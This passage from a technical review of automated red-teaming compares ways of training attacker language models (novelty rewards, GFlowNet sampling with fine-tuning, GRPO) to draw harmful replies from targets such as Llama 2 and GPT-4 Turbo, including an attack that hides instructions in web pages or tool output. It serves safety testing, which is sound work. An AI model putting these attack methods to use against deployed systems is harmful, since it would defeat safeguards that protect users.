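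Hong and colleagues then attacked Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which developers had trained extensively to avoid toxic replies, and found 196 prompts that their classifier counted as successes. Some of these look like classifier errors. One prompt was a question about the most important thing a child can do for a parent. The target gave a polite but confused answer, that children can't support their parents, and the classifier gave this an 85% probability of being toxic. Lee and colleagues later found that a hate-speech classifier gave scores of 0.72 to 0.96 to exchanges in which the same target had plainly refused, while Llama Guard scored them at 0.02 or less. A novelty reward could make this problem worse, since it would reward each new way of fooling the classifier.

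### Rewarding difference from past attempts

Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, let the attacker make several attempts at each goal while it could see its earlier ones. From the second attempt on, they multiplied the reward for success by a term based on

$$1-\max_{t<T}\ \mathrm{sim}(x_t,x_T),$$

where $x_T$ is the new prompt, $x_t$ is an earlier attempt and sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A near copy of any earlier attempt therefore earns little even if it works.

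Embeddings also reflect the topic of a prompt, so the researchers tried a version that measures style. They subtracted the part of each embedding that the goals in the batch could explain, then compared what was left. They also penalized long prompts, because attackers had learned to make their prompts look different by adding arbitrary text.

The table shows the results of attacks on GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three training runs and ten attempts per goal. Higher figures mean more variety.

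| Attacker | Variety | Variety of style | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96 |
| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69 |
| Varied goals, rewarded for staying near an example | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89 |
| Also rewarded for difference from past attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86 |
| Also rewarded for difference in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79 |

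When rewarded only for success, the attacker kept almost no variety. The varied goals and the example restored nearly half of the untrained attacker's variety, and rewarding difference from past attempts added a little more. The novelty rewards did worse than either. With them, the attacker's success rate varied widely between runs (69%, plus or minus 42 points), and Beutel and colleagues read the resulting prompts and found them fairly uniform despite their higher variety score.

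The more varied prompts were also less relevant to the goals, and most of them missed the harm they were supposed to test. The success rates in the table come from a general moderation classifier. When a goal-specific judge checked whether the target had carried out the goal, the attacker without the difference reward succeeded 15% of the time, and the attackers with it only 3%.

In a second task, the attacker hid instructions in a web page or tool output that the target was reading. All the trained attackers scored 0.20 or 0.21 for variety, close to the untrained attacker's 0.23, whether or not they were rewarded for difference. Varied goals were apparently enough to keep the prompts varied overall. Only variety in style increased, from 0.56 to 0.62, and that gain is smaller than the variation between runs.

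### A general-purpose attacker from 2026

These experiments used attackers that are old and small by current standards. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They wanted an attacker that could pursue goals it had never trained on, so they tested it on goals outside its training domain. Each of the roughly 36,000 training inputs combined a goal, a specific example of it and a suggested way to disguise the request.

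Without a variety reward, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goals it had trained on, compared with 34% for the untrained model. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Among the trained attackers, though, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks. The attackers often used the examples and disguises in their inputs, which probably helped.

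Padmakumar and colleagues then added a variety reward. In one setup, it slightly lowered the attacker's success on familiar goals, raised it on unfamiliar ones, and made the successful attacks more varied than even the untrained model's. But when they added it to the setup that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded. They couldn't explain the collapse but suggest further tuning might fix it. Each result comes from a single run.

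The form of their reward may matter. The attacker earned it for prompts that differed from a fixed set of the untrained model's attacks, not from its own recent prompts. This didn't directly penalize repetition, so an attacker could in principle score well by repeating one prompt that was very different from the untrained model's.

### Why variety-seeking attackers can still narrow

Yun and colleagues argue that attackers designed for variety still settle on a few easy kinds of prompt. Once an attacker has found prompts that earn a high reward, it gains little by searching elsewhere. In one of their examples, three prompts from a variety-seeking attacker were all rewordings of a request to find where someone lives.

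Their results for novelty rewards are discouraging. Targets trained on a novelty-rewarded attacker's prompts withstood 82.9% of the test attacks on average, compared with 81.5% for a plain attacker's prompts, a difference well within the variation between runs. When they used prompts found against a small model to train Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, it withstood 66.6% of attacks after training on the plain attacker's prompts and 64.3% after training on the novelty-rewarded attacker's. Prompts from an untrained attacker that had only been shown a few examples did better than both, at 71.8%.

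Retraining the target while training the attacker raised the figure for Llama 3.3 to 99.3%. The test attacks included some from this method, which favors it, but the gap is large. The method also strengthened attackers trained with plain or novelty rewards, so a changing target can push an attacker toward new attack families even without a reward for variety. Tava's retrained targets only delayed narrowing, but Tava's attackers kept their weights throughout, whereas Yun and colleagues reset their attackers' weights after every target update.

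### Fine-tuning on successes that a sampler collected

Lee and colleagues offer the best case for plain fine-tuning. Their attacker, a small GPT-2 model, learned first as a generative flow network (the sampling stage) and then by supervised fine-tuning. With the settings they used, the reward for a prompt $x$ in the sampling stage is

$$R(x)=p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,g(x)^{10},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the prompt's probability under the starting model and $g(x)$ is the geometric mean of the judge's scores for five replies. Training minimises

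$$\big(\log Z+\log \pi_\theta(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2,$$

where $Z$ is a constant that the model learns along the way. The loss reaches zero when the attacker writes every prompt with probability $R(x)/Z$. If it writes a successful prompt more often than that, the update makes the prompt less likely, which success filtering never does directly. To keep exploring, the attacker samples at temperatures between 0.5 and 2.0 and relearns from a store of earlier prompts.

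This reward has the same form as the ideal result of ten rounds of success filtering, $p_0(x)s(x)^{10}$. If each family's success rate in the four-family example were used as its score, a perfect sampler would write prompts from family D 99.8% of the time. Sampling in proportion to a reward therefore preserves variety only among prompts that score about equally well. Its advantage over success filtering is that its target distribution stays fixed, while filtering narrows the distribution further with every round.

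The fine-tuning stage gives equal weight to every stored prompt with a judge score above 0.7 and reasonably natural wording, which undoes some of the reward's preferences. Two of Lee and colleagues' example prompts drew harmful replies about equally often, but one was more than $10^{24}$ times as likely as the other under the starting model. A perfect sampler would almost never produce the less likely prompt, but if it turned up during exploration, fine-tuning gave it the same weight as the other.

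The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful reply, averaged over five runs. Every trained attacker learned by attacking Gemma 2B, and the other columns show how well its prompts worked on models it had not trained against.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown five examples | 18.3 | 8.1 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuned on existing harmful prompts | 3.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
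| Plain reinforcement learning | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 90.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling stage only | 11.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 43.6 |
| Sampling and fine-tuning stages | 85.2 | 27.4 | 52.0 | 66.6 |

Without the fine-tuning stage, the attacker succeeded against Gemma 2B 11.6% of the time, less often than an untrained attacker that had seen five examples. Fine-tuning on the prompts the sampler had found raised the rate to 85.2%. That stage started from the model in the table's second row, which had been trained only by supervised fine-tuning on existing harmful prompts and rarely succeeded.

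Lee and colleagues also plotted variety as they changed how steeply the reward favored harmful replies. The sampler by itself lost either variety or success, while the fine-tuned attacker kept both across a wide range of settings.

### Where the narrowing comes from

The fine-tuning stage trains the attacker on pooled successes from one round of filtering, so these results show that fine-tuning on successes doesn't have to make an attacker narrow. But the sampling stage already encouraged variety, so they don't show that an attacker stays varied without special effort.

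Yun and colleagues' comparison of their attacker with Lee and colleagues' is more informative, because both attackers used the same number of judge queries and ended with the same fine-tuning step. The large gap between them when each attacked models defended against the other therefore comes from how they collected their successful prompts. Yun and colleagues' attacker collected them against a changing target, while Lee and colleagues' used a fixed one, and the more varied training set produced the attacker with the wider range.

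This suggests that the main problem is where the successful prompts come from. But in an ordinary loop, the fine-tuned attacker writes the next training set, so the source of the prompts can't be separated from the fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned attacker was never trained on its own output, so their results don't show how it would have done after four rounds. It also trained on far more data than a late round of MART might supply. Against Llama 2 7B, the sampler collected 9,021 usable prompts.

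They also tried replacing the sampler with an attacker trained on novelty rewards, but that attacker found no successes against Llama 2 7B, so there was nothing to fine-tune on. The result shows that the sampler explored better, but not what fine-tuning does to a narrow set of successes.

A cleaner experiment would test every combination of two starting sets and two training lengths. The first training set would come either from the attacker's own samples or from a sampler like Lee and colleagues', with the same number of prompts in each. The attacker would then train either once or for four rounds on its own new successes. If the attackers that started from the sampler's prompts also lost variety over four rounds, the feedback loop would be the cause, and a varied start would only delay the loss.

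### Giving rare successes more weight

Developers could build a variety reward into success filtering by dividing each success's weight, normally 1, by the current share of its family, so that successes from rare families count for more. The share then cancels out of the update, and an attacker that copies the weighted data perfectly uses each family in proportion to its success rate.

In the four-family example, the attacker would use A, B, C and D for 7%, 13%, 27% and 53% of its prompts after one round, and these shares would not change in later rounds. Its success rate would be 28%, with 3.1 effective families, whereas four rounds of ordinary success filtering would give a success rate of 37.5% and 1.5 effective families.

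This method has the same drawbacks as taking equal numbers of successes from every family, and the shortage of data is worse. Out of 1,000 attempts, family A would supply only about three successes, each with a weight of 15. No one appears to have tested the method on attacker models.

### Cost and stability

Lee and colleagues timed each method against Llama 2 7B. Reinforcement learning took 5 days and 7 hours without novelty rewards and 4 days and 7 hours with them. The sampling stage took 1 day and 18 hours, and the fine-tuning stage added about 2 hours with half the GPU memory. These times probably depend on how long the researchers chose to train each attacker. Success filtering would avoid the sampling stage but would still take time to generate its own attempts.

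Variety rewards add settings that developers have to get right. Hong and colleagues note that the weights on their novelty rewards need tuning and may depend on the model and task, and Beutel and colleagues report large differences between runs and sensitivity to the design of the reward. Kwon and colleagues describe generative flow networks as prone to unstable training and mode collapse, especially when the judge's scores are noisy. These problems come partly from having to estimate the normalizing constant $Z$. Kwon and colleagues' version compares prompts in pairs, which makes $Z$ cancel out, and adds a safeguard against gibberish.

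Supervised fine-tuning has no competing rewards to balance, and it can reuse old data without another round of sampling. Lee and colleagues rescored the sampler's stored prompts against each new target, kept the ones that worked, and repeated only the fine-tuning stage. The resulting attackers did much better against the new targets than the original attacker.
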